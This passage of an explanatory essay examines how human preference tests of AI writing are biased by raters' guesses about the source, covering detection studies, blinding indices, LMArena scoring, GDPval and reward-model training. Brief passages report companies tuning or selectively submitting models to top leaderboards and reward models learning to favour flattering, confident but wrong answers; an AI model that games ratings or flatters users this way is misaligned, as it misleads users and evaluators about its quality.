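Suppose an AI text wins 55% of comparisons among raters who have no belief about its source, but only 40% among those who recognize it as AI writing. If a share g of the raters recognize it, the measured win rate is:

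(1 − g) × 55% + g × 40%

If half of the raters recognize the AI text, its win rate is 47.5%. The human text then appears to win, although raters with no belief about the source prefer the AI text. The AI's lead disappears once a third of the raters recognize its text.

Raters also guess wrong. Suppose the AI text wins 70% of comparisons among those who mistake it for the human text, and call their share h. The win rate becomes:

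(1 − g − h) × 55% + g × 40% + h × 70%

If 20% of raters guess right and 40% guess wrong, the AI wins 58% of comparisons, 3 points more than if nobody had guessed.

In this example, a right guess lowers the AI's win rate by 15 points and a wrong guess raises it by 15, so the formula shortens to 55% − 15 points × (g − h), where g − h is the share of right guesses minus the share of wrong ones. Readers who guess at about chance level, as in the Villanova study, may hold firm beliefs and still produce an accurate average, because the effects of their right and wrong guesses cancel out. Porter and Machery's poetry readers were right 46.6% of the time, which would raise the AI's win rate here by only about 1 point.

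Real raters may not fit this model. A right guess may have a larger effect than a wrong one, and people who recognize AI text may read more closely and have different tastes.

### Guesses about moral arguments

In *A moral Turing test*, Basile Garcia, Crystal Qian and Stefano Palminteri gave 60 scenarios to 30 people and to two versions of GPT-3.5. Some scenarios had no moral stakes, such as deciding when to buy a new computer. In others, saving several people meant harming one, either indirectly (diverting a runaway boxcar) or directly (pushing someone off a bridge). Each answer was a yes or no with a written reason. Another 230 people then read roughly 45 answers each. They guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with the decision and with the reason.

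Participants guessed the source correctly 64% of the time when the AI answers came from the older version and 71% when they came from the newer one. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 rewrite the older version's answers to be shorter and simpler, with occasional typos. Accuracy then fell below 60% for the direct-harm dilemmas but was still better than chance.

The table shows whose answers participants agreed with more, with standardised effect sizes.

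| Scenario | By true source | By guessed source |
|---|---|---|
| No moral stakes | Human (0.58) | Human (0.67) |
| Indirect harm | No significant difference | Human (0.31) |
| Direct harm | AI (0.49) | Human (0.50) |

In the direct-harm dilemmas, participants agreed more with the AI's answers but also agreed more with answers they believed were human, so they must have thought people wrote many of the AI answers they liked. The gap in agreement between answers they guessed were human and answers they guessed were AI was not significant in every case. It was only 0.11 for the newer version's answers to these dilemmas.

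The participants knew that AI had written some of the answers, and they earned 5 cents for each correct guess, so they had more reason to think about the source than raters in an ordinary blind test. The researchers collected the data in 2024, and the accuracies may not hold for current models.

### Belief and dislike

Participants agreed less with answers they attributed to AI, which Garcia and colleagues call an anti-AI bias. That term implies that the guess lowered agreement, but participants may have guessed AI because they disagreed. Suppose beliefs about the source affect nobody's opinion, and participants agree with 50 of 100 answers. If they attribute 20 of those 50 to AI, along with 30 of the other 50, they will have agreed with 40% of the supposed AI answers and 60% of the supposed human ones. Porter and Machery also explain their poetry readers' wrong guesses by the readers' opinions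 of the poems.

The wording of an answer can also affect which source raters guess and whether they agree with the answer. In the rewritten set, participants tended to attribute answers containing words such as "save" and "sacrificing" to AI, and to disagree with answers that used cost-benefit vocabulary. Yet the AI models were no more likely than people to endorse sacrificing one person for several.

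Typos offer a rough test of whether participants' beliefs about who wrote an answer affect how much they agree with it. Participants were more likely to think a person wrote an answer if it contained typos. If that belief raised agreement, answers with typos should have received more agreement, but Garcia and colleagues found no such link. This is evidence against a large effect of belief, although the typos themselves may have lowered agreement and hidden the effect.

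Not every study finds a gap between the ratings of people who guess AI and those who guess a human. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), AI wrote all the health dialogues. Participants rated credibility at 4.11 when they guessed AI, 4.18 when they guessed a human and 4.10 when they were unsure.

Outside the laboratory, researchers often don't even know whether a guess is correct. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon reviews in which reviewers accuse books of being AI-written, but does not determine whether they recognize AI text or misjudge human writing.

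### Who recognizes AI text

The best detectors of AI text in recent studies are people who often write with AI. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to judge whether humans or AI had written English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Each human article had an AI counterpart with the same title and subtitle.

| First set of 60 articles | Frequent users (5 people) | Others (4 people) |
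|---|---|---|
| AI articles correctly identified | 92.7% | 56.7% |
| Human articles mistaken for AI | 4.0% | 51.7% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.39 | 4.03 |

The frequent users then judged four more sets, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles. They most often mentioned predictable sentence patterns and vocabulary such as "testament" and "crucial".

A majority vote exaggerates how often a blind test fails, because each rater's choice depends on that rater's own belief about the source. Individually, the five raters averaged about 91% correct. One identified only 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro as AI-written, and none of those written after the researchers told the model to avoid known signs of AI writing. This rater took contractions and slang as signs of a human author.

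One of the first five people Russell and colleagues tested edited AI text every day and identified it almost perfectly, so they recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. All four did well, which supports the link between experience and skill, but five experts selected this way cannot show how common the skill is among frequent users.

General readers do worse, and results from 2026 vary:

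- Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people. Their ratings of how likely a text was to come from a machine barely differed between human and AI texts (an effect size of 0.04).
- Lancaster University's *Text editions* describes an open online quiz about hotel reviews. By July 20, 2026, it had 7,066 scored responses, with an average of 64.8% correct. The participants chose to take the quiz, some of them as part of their training, so they do not represent the public.

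Knowing the subject does not necessarily help raters identify the source. In *Confidence without consensus?*, clinicians correctly classified 62.4% of human-written urology abstracts but only 49.3% of AI-written ones.

In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies of text, images and voices from 2025 and 2026. People's accuracy in distinguishing AI content ranged from 28% to 100%. Ramos concludes that people generally cannot do this reliably better than chance. For text, only 2 of 24 estimates were significantly above 50%.

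That count understates what some readers can do, because Ramos based the margins of error on the number of raters and ignored how many texts each one judged. In one study, two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy course identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. With a sample size of two, the margin of error still includes 50%, so a result that is not significantly above chance may come from raters who are very good at the task.

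### Why accuracy varies so much

Experience with AI writing explains part of the range, and raters' expectations may explain more. Ramos describes a study by Kober and colleagues in which people chatted by text with a human or an AI. Those who knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not. The study had only 21 participants, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

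How well raters guess the source also depends on the AI text. A model writes differently when researchers ask it to avoid its usual phrases, and fine-tuning can change its style further. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* lists genre, language and the way researchers present the texts as other factors, and concludes that existing studies differ in too many ways to tell why their results disagree.

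Researchers who run a blind test cannot assume their raters will guess the source as accurately as raters in another study did. A panel of novelists might include several people who edit AI drafts every day, or nobody who has ever used a chatbot.

### What expert panels react to

In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study of AI imitations of authors, trained writers judging quality preferred prompted AI's prose to human prose only 27% of the time. If they recognized the AI excerpts, this figure reflects both their judgment of the writing and their reaction to its source.

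If the experts had no real preference and recognized every AI excerpt, their dislike of AI would have to lower its win rate by 23 points, from 50% to 27%, to produce that result alone. When Ovsyannikova and colleagues told people which messages of support came from AI, AI's share of choices fell by 11 or 12 points. An effect of that size would explain about half of the gap, and less if the experts missed some AI excerpts. But writers whose income AI threatens may react more strongly than online participants.

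Differences between the AI models also suggest that quality mattered. The experts chose Claude 43% of the time but GPT-4o and Gemini only 19% each. The detection program Pangram flagged 97% of the 150 prompted excerpts, so it caught at least 45 of Claude's 50. If the experts had recognized AI as well as Pangram did and marked it down regardless of quality, all three models should have done about equally badly. However, people may miss Claude's writing more often than Pangram does. The clinicians who judged urology abstracts identified only 40% of Claude's as AI-written.

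Chakrabarty and colleagues found that experts tended to reject excerpts with high Pangram scores. Pangram flagged nearly all the prompted AI excerpts and no human ones, so the score adds almost no information beyond an excerpt's true source. The link is therefore little evidence that AI habits put the experts off. The table converts the published coefficients for the score into odds ratios and compares them with those for the source.

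| Prompted AI | AI source instead of human | Pangram score of 1 instead of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Lay readers, style | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| Lay readers, quality | 1.82 | 1.82 |

The columns are nearly identical, which suggests that the analysis included the human excerpts and that the score mostly reflected whether a human or an AI wrote each excerpt. If so, the link shows little more than that experts preferred human writing.

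Detector scores can show that fine-tuning removed patterns a program recognizes, but they can't show what readers noticed. *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination* cites research in which statistical analysis of style separated human from AI text almost perfectly, while most people rely on intuition.

The experts' change of mind after fine-tuning could mean that the AI's prose improved or only that it became harder to recognize. A cliché can be both a flaw in the writing and a clue to its source. Cliché density and two other measures of style together accounted for 25% of the link between Pangram's scores and the experts' choices, but even that share could reflect dislike of the style or suspicion that AI wrote it. Researchers could learn more by giving experts human excerpts with just as many clichés. If the experts disliked those as much while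 believing that people wrote them, the clichés themselves would be the problem.

### Making the source harder to guess

One remedy is to remove obvious clues. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting clinical trials, recommends that researchers describe how they made treatments look, smell or taste alike. Researchers comparing texts can similarly match their length, layout and spelling.

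*Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) compared AI and sonographer estimates on 3,495 heart ultrasound scans. For each scan, either an AI or a sonographer (an ultrasound specialist) first estimated how much of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber leaves with each beat. A cardiologist then corrected the estimate without knowing its source. The AI could have marked every heartbeat on a scan, but it marked only one so that the source would be harder to guess.

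Matching AI and human answers on features such as length can remove part of what researchers want to measure. Shortening ChatGPT's medical answers, for example, would also remove some of their empathy. When Garcia and colleagues rewrote the AI's answers to seem more human, participants no longer agreed with the AI's answers significantly more than with human ones in direct-harm dilemmas. The rewriting may have removed good reasoning along with clues to the source. Participants also still used first-person wording, which the researchers had not matched, to tell the sources apart.

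Another remedy is to mention AI only after the ratings are complete. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, participants first compared moral judgments by GPT-4 and by people without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They rated GPT-4's higher on almost every quality. Afterwards they tried to identify which judgments were GPT-4's, and they did better than chance.

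Hiding from raters that AI was involved works only if they do not suspect it, and researchers have to explain it to them afterwards. More than a billion people use AI, so many raters in late 2026 will probably consider whether AI was involved without being prompted.

### Asking raters what they guessed

Researchers can also ask raters to guess the source, preferably after all the ratings, so that the question does not make them think about AI while they judge. A "can't tell" option helps separate beliefs from random guesses. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, asked 251 judges which of two opinion pieces a human had written, although both writers had access to the same chatbot. In 54% of cases, the judges chose the piece whose writer Tabach had warned about an AI detector. So a forced guess can produce a pattern even when neither answer is right.

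Clinical researchers summarize such guesses with blinding indices. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, compare three of them. Bang's index is the share of right guesses minus the share of wrong ones, with "don't know" answers included in the total. It is therefore the same as g − h in the model above. When the AI had made the first estimate in the heart study, cardiologists guessed right 557 times and wrong 427 times, and were unsure 756 times:

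(557 − 427) ÷ 1,740 = 0.07

The index was 0.09 for the sonographers' estimates. Researchers usually call blinding good if the index is between −0.2 and 0.2, but Muñoz Laguna and colleagues describe these cutoffs as ad hoc. In the earlier example, where each guess moves the AI's win rate by 15 points, an index of 0.2 lowers the win rate by 3 points, enough to turn a 52% win into a 49% loss. If 71% of guesses were right and there were no "don't know" answers, as in Garcia and colleagues' experiment, the index would be 0.42 and the win rate would fall by more than 6 points.

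The index for one group can also mislead. In an acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues discuss, all 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed that it was real, which gives an index of 1. But 19 of the 21 who received a sham treatment also thought it was real, so the two groups had similar beliefs. Raters who assume a person wrote every text would seem perfectly informed if researchers looked only at the human texts.

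No index measures how much the guesses changed the ratings, but researchers can investigate this by comparing AI and human work among raters who made the same guess. In the heart study, cardiologists who were unsure of the source corrected AI estimates by 1.72 percentage points less than sonographers' estimates. The difference was only 0.18 points when they guessed AI. Their beliefs about the source may have reduced the AI's advantage. Alternatively, since they guessed after making their corrections, they may have guessed mainly when they saw a large error.

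### Correcting for guesses

*The difference between 'placebo group' and 'placebo control'* (Szigeti, Nutt and colleagues, 2023) estimates what a trial would have found with perfect blinding. Participants took either tiny doses of psychedelic drugs or empty capsules and guessed which they had taken, and 72% of the guesses were right. When the researchers gave right and wrong guesses equal weight, as if participants had guessed at chance, the drugs' apparent effect on mood fell from 6.4 points to 2.7 and was no longer statistically significant.

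The same method works for pairs of texts. Suppose 80% of raters guess the source correctly and choose the AI text 40% of the time, while the other 20% guess wrong and choose it 70% of the time. The measured win rate is 46%, but it would be 55% if the two groups were weighted equally.

This correction fails if raters base their guesses on their preferences. Suppose every rater guesses that AI wrote the text they like less. Then everyone who guesses right has rejected the AI text, and everyone who guesses wrong has chosen it. Weighting the two groups equally would always give the AI a win rate of 50%, even if it had won 90% of the comparisons.

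Clinical researchers have the same difficulty, because patients who feel better may guess that they received the real drug. *Do randomized clinical trials with inadequate blinding report enhanced placebo effects* links this uncertainty to why CONSORT, the reporting standard for trials, no longer requires reports on whether blinding succeeded. *Expectancy Effects Cannot Be Neglected in MDMA-Assisted Therapy Research* recommends finding out why patients made their guesses, since a guess based on side effects is more worrying than one based on recovery. Raters could likewise say whether they suspected AI because of a telltale phrase or because the argument was weak. Their explanations may be wrong, since people do not always know what influenced them.

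Assigning source labels at random avoids the problem of cause and effect, because the researchers decide what each rater is told. But being told the source may affect ratings differently from suspecting it. Labels also work only if raters notice and believe them. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), participants rated AI-written relationship advice above human advice whichever label it carried, but 31% of them failed a recall check. If those people ignored the labels, the measured label effect would be only 69% of the effect on everyone else. Raters as skilled as Russell and colleagues' frequent users might also ignore a false label because they could tell from the text that it was wrong.

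## What human-preference evaluations of models measure

AI companies use blind comparisons to rank and train their models. AI wrote both texts in most of these comparisons, so the winner has only beaten another model. Fewer tests compare a model's work with a professional's.

### Votes between two unnamed models

The best-known preference leaderboard, a ranking computed from people's votes, is LMArena. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and now calls itself Arena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or calls a tie. Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also ranks players in sports and video games:

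P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) ÷ 400))

If model A has 1,500 points and model B has 1,400, the exponent is −100 ÷ 400, or −0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, A's expected win rate is 1 ÷ 1.56, or about 64%.

| Lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Arena's expected win rates depend only on the differences between models' scores, so adding 1,000 points to every score would not change them. Arena compares models only with other models, so even the highest score doesn't imply that a model is better than people. Two models could both write better than a professional, or both write worse. To find out, Arena would have to include human answers in the same comparisons.

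The Bradley–Terry formula can rank two models that were never compared directly because it assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. This assumption can fail when voters have different tastes. Suppose a third of voters rank three models in the order A, B, C, another third prefer B, C, A, and the rest prefer C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the votes. Bradley–Terry gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports that groups of voters in LMArena's data often have opposite preferences between the same two models.

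### Who votes, and on which questions

Arena's voters are anonymous volunteers who choose their own questions. A model that is good at answering those questions will rank higher than it would with other users.

Arena tries to correct for this by publishing separate rankings for different kinds of request. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the Arena Expert ranking, launched in November 2025, uses only the 5.5% of requests that show the most specific and demanding reasoning. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* reports that this ranking separates the best models more clearly. But Arena selects the requests, not the people who make them. Someone who asks a hard question about contract law may be a lawyer, a student or a tenant, and may not be able to tell which answer is right.

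Voters may also know which model they are reading. Arena discards conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity, which account for less than 4% of all votes. This filter catches questions such as "What is your name?" but doesn't catch voters who recognize a favourite chatbot by its phrasing, as people who often write with AI might.

Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary single-model chats into contests between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these contests showed a related bias towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. They may have already liked that company's style, or the new answer may have fitted better with what came before. They also favoured the answer on the left. Arena now adjusts its scores for both effects.

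### Length, formatting and cheerfulness

In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, adjusted the rankings for style. They added terms to the Bradley–Terry model for the length of the answers and for the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. For length alone, the model becomes:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + g × (length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

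The researchers use the votes to estimate g, which measures how much voters favour the longer answer. Dividing the difference in length by the combined length makes it relative. An answer of 520 tokens (words or parts of words) against one of 500 gives a value of 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33.

After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length mattered far more than formatting. In LMArena's later version of the analysis, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, the coefficient for length was 0.238, about eight times the 0.029 for headings.

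The adjustment can remove some of a model's real advantage, because a long answer may win by containing a useful explanation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary length experimentally and so cannot separate the effect of length from that of useful content. The adjustment also needs checking for each kind of task. In August 2025, Arena stopped applying it by default to web search answers because style affected votes differently there.

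Tone affects votes too. Arena had a model classify answers from very negative to very positive and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the win rate expected from a 100-point lead in rating. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked a chatbot to insult them. When Arena adjusted for tone and emoji as well as formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in rank and Claude 3.7 rose. Models that write more positively may also give better answers, so tone may not account for the whole difference.

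A cheerful tone is different from flattery, since an answer can flatter users by calmly telling them that they are right. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) cites research in which people were less sensitive to errors than advanced models were, and favoured answers that agreed with their own views. Users who vote right after reading would reward that kind of flattery, because they have not yet acted on the advice.

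Meta's experimental model shows how a company can use such preferences. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the publicly downloadable version of Llama 4 Maverick and tightened its rules.

Voters may also react to speed. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for how long answers take to load, as well as for length and formatting. In September 2025, the leaderboard ranked GPT-5 Chat first and Claude Opus 4.1 second.

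### The Leaderboard Illusion

Companies can also gain by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million votes and 243 models, and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4.

Submitting many models and reporting only the best score inflates the result, just as generating 20 stories and entering the best one does. If a company submits 50 identical models and each receives 3,000 votes against equally good opponents, each score will have a standard error of about 6 points. The highest of the 50 scores will on average be 2.25 standard errors, or about 14 points, above the true score that all the models share.

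Singh and colleagues tested two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The 17-point gap is well within the margin of error and corresponds to a win rate of only 52%, so the result mainly shows that small differences in rank mean little. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

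The size of the benefit is in dispute. One passage of the paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while another reports about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 calculated above, and said the gain would disappear as new votes came in.

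Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different gains. New votes remove the part of the score that was luck, but not the lead of a version that voters really do like more, perhaps because its answers are longer and more cheerful. LMArena regards choosing that version as an improvement to the product, and said in a statement quoted by The Decoder that it was "a positive thing" if testing helps companies optimize for millions of people's preferences. Whether the product improves depends on what those people can judge.

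Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), companies could still test several unreleased model versions as of April 30, 2026. Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release.

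### A leaderboard with recruited voters

The recruitment website Prolific runs a leaderboard called HUMAINE and chooses its voters. Petrova and colleagues, who work there, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each person chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models at least three times, and then compared them on four qualities and overall. The researchers weighted the results to match each country's census.

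Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first of 28 models, with a 95.6% probability of being the best on this measure. Other models' ranks depended on who was voting. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second among young people and tenth among those aged 55 and over.

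Some of these differences are noise, because many lower-ranked models had almost the same score and could easily change places. But noise should affect all three kinds of group, so the larger difference for age is probably real. A leaderboard whose volunteers are mostly young could therefore rank a different model first than one with a representative sample, even if every vote is honest.

Voters were much less certain about some qualities than others, calling a tie in only 10% of overall comparisons but in 65% of those on "trust, ethics and safety". An ordinary chat about sport or cooking may never reveal whether a model is trustworthy, so someone who picks an overall winner has probably not taken trustworthiness into account.

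Petrova and colleagues have an interest in showing that recruited samples matter, since Prolific sells access to them, but they have published their data, so others can check the result. HUMAINE's voters are still lay raters on most topics. Recruiting them by age makes them more representative of the public but no better at spotting a mistake in a tax calculation.

### GDPval and professional work

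OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses expert raters and a human comparison class. It covers 44 well-paid, mostly computer-based occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and mechanical engineers, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output.

Professionals in each occupation wrote tasks based on their own work and supplied the finished product, such as a legal document, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. They needed at least four years' experience (the average was 14) and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. The full test has 1,320 tasks, and the published scores come from a subset of 220, which take a professional almost seven hours each on average.

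Other professionals in the same occupation then received the request and its reference files and ranked the human and AI versions without being told which was which. They spent more than an hour on each comparison. Each model completed every task three times, and three graders judged each version, for a total of nine comparisons per task for each model.

The graders may still have recognized some of the AI work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Patwardhan and colleagues removed clues to the source from file names but left the work itself unchanged.

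Two human graders agreed 71% of the time. If there were no ties and wins were split evenly, that would be a kappa of 0.42, about the same as the literary experts' agreement on the quality of prose from prompted AI.

### How the scores have changed

The usual GDPval score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

| Model | Reported | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 47.6% |
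| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5. The company's September announcement of a newer model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists other tests of professional work but gives no GDPval score. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran GPT-6 Astra on the GDPval tasks and found that it took 24 steps per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. The number of steps measures efficiency rather than the quality of the work.

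Counting ties as successes inflates the model's score. If the two sides are equally good and 20% of comparisons are ties, each side wins 40%, and the model scores 60%. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' 2026 poster on *GDPval* still sets parity at 50%, so a model that scores just above that can have lost more comparisons than it won. But the professionals won only 15.1% of GPT-5.5's comparisons, so the model won more often than they did unless about 70% or more were ties.

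### What beating one deliverable shows

Each task has a single human version. If another equally skilled professional had also done each task, graders should have preferred the two human versions about equally often. A model that wins far more often than it loses is therefore probably better at these tasks than a typical member of OpenAI's panel. That is a strong result, given how experienced the panel was.

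A model that usually beats individual professionals is not necessarily better than the best ones. If three people each have an independent 15% chance of beating the model on a task, at least one of them will beat it on about 39% of tasks (1 − 0.85³). A company can ask its most suitable employee or have a colleague check the work, so the model has to meet a higher standard than one person's single attempt.

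The graders also combined several qualities in one preference. In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest and was especially good at layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. An accountant might therefore reasonably choose GPT-5, even though it came second. Formatting can also change quickly without any gain in expertise. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its files for visual errors and picked the best of four attempts, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

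A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. Other professionals reviewed a sample of the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's. They most often called it acceptable but weaker than the human version. They rated about 29% of it bad or worse, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, for example because of a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of cases, they disagreed with the first grader and preferred the model's version.

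GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times as fast as the professionals, but an expert needed an average of 109 minutes to review a result and would have to redo the task if it was not good enough. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that trying the model first would make an expert only 1.12 times as fast. If 85% of the results were usable and the review took just as long, the same formula would make an expert about 2.3 times as fast.

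GDPval's requests contain almost everything needed to do the task, whereas real employees often have to find out what a client wants. In a separate experiment, the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, and GPT-5 did worse. GDPval also leaves out work that depends on conversations with colleagues, private information or specialist company software. A high score is good evidence that a model can produce a well-defined document, but weaker evidence that it can do the whole job.

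### Would a client accept the work?

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as video animation, architecture and game development. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. At launch, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of the projects. AI agents have improved a great deal since then, so this figure doesn't reflect what current systems can do.

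At about the same time, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat professionals in almost half of GDPval's comparisons. The projects are a likely reason for this gap. Many of the freelance jobs were longer and required several kinds of software, and a client cannot use an animation with a missing scene, however good the rest looks. The different question does not explain the gap, because reviewers found much of GPT-5's losing work on GDPval acceptable, so asking about acceptance could have raised the models' scores there.

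The two tests also suit different decisions. A win rate is useful to an employer choosing between two finished versions, while an acceptance rate is useful to someone who wants to hand over a whole project and pay for the result. A model can beat a careless freelancer with work that no client would accept, or lose to an outstanding one with work that most clients would accept.

### How votes become training data

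Preferences do more than rank finished models. LMArena wrote in 2024 that most language models are trained with a model judge or a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people will prefer. Training with a reward model usually has four steps:

1. The chatbot writes two answers to the same request, and a rater picks one. Developers collect many thousands of such choices.
2. They train the reward model to give each answer a number, called its reward, so that the chosen answer tends to get the higher one. The predicted chance that raters prefer A to B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(reward of B − reward of A)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula on another scale. A difference of 0.58 in reward corresponds to a 64% win rate, or 100 points on Arena.
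3. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training program adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty if its writing strays too far from the original, because the reward model is unreliable on text unlike the examples it learned from.
4. People compare the new answers, and their choices can serve as data for the next round.

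Arena's votes can enter this process directly, because Arena publishes some of its data and shares conversations with companies that test unreleased models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data by April 2025.

A reward model learns the preferences of the people whose choices it is trained on. In a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, lay readers preferred GPT-4o's imitations of famous authors to the human ones 62% of the time, while trained writers did so only 19% of the time. A reward model that reproduced the lay readers' choices would score GPT-4o's text 0.49 higher than the human text (the natural logarithm of 0.62 ÷ 0.38), and one that reproduced the trained writers' choices would score it 1.45 lower. Training a chatbot with one reward model or the other would push its style in opposite directions.

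### How the gap with experts can widen

Early in training, lay and expert raters probably want many of the same changes. Suppose correcting an obvious mistake raises an answer's score by 2 points with both groups, while adding confident, cheerful padding raises it by 1 point with lay raters and lowers it by 1 point with experts. A developer who follows lay votes will make both changes. Once the obvious mistakes are gone, only padding still raises the lay score, and each further round of it lowers the expert score.

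The remaining mistakes are those that lay raters cannot see. Petrova and colleagues cite a finding by Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo that human feedback gives too little weight to factual errors and is biased by an assertive tone. A reward model trained on such feedback can learn to score confident answers highly even when they are wrong.

An experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* shows how strongly training can fit a model to one source of requests and preferences. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit on other tasks was limited. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 requests and uses a model judge instead of human voters, so the gain might not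 carry over to the real leaderboard. The experiment had no expert raters, so it does not show that experts liked the model less.

Lay and expert approval can rise together. Fine-tuning a model on authors' books led both the lay and expert panels in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study to favor its output, though that training used published prose rather than preference votes.

### Changing who supplies the preferences

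HUMAINE compares how different groups of people judge finished models. Its results suggest what would happen if developers trained models on those groups' choices. A company choosing between models would pick Magistral Medium if it used the votes of Americans under 35 and Gemini 2.5 Pro if it used those of older people. Petrova and colleagues warn that training on the preferences of a narrow, technically minded group could create a loop in which models suit that group better and better and everyone else worse, though they did not train any models to test this.

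Developers can also build the reward around expert standards. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, trained an AI, Faraday, to reproduce results from scientific papers. A model judge scored each attempt on criteria such as whether the experiment tested the paper's claim. To check the judge, the researchers paid 20 people who had or were studying for a PhD £150 per task and collected 117 rankings of attempts. Where the judge rated Faraday above Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the experts agreed overall.

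In this study, experts checked the reward instead of supplying every preference, which keeps the cost down. But the researchers did not train a second version on lay preferences, so the effect of the choice of raters is unknown. A direct test would train one copy of a model on lay people's preferences and another on experts' preferences about the same answers, then have new raters from both groups compare the two models' answers.

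### The case for lay preferences

Most people who use chatbots are not experts in what they ask about, so a product that experts admire but non-experts dislike has failed most of its users. Arena's voters have an advantage over any panel because they ask their own questions and know what they wanted to find out. Preferring a short list to an essay, or a friendly answer to a cold one, is not a mistake that an expert ought to correct. Experts can also have narrow tastes, as the literary panel may have had.

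This is a good argument for letting lay people judge tone, clarity and format. It is much weaker for facts, because users want a correct answer even when they cannot recognize one. That includes answers about health, the most common subject of HUMAINE's conversations at 12.9%.

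## When the rater is an AI model

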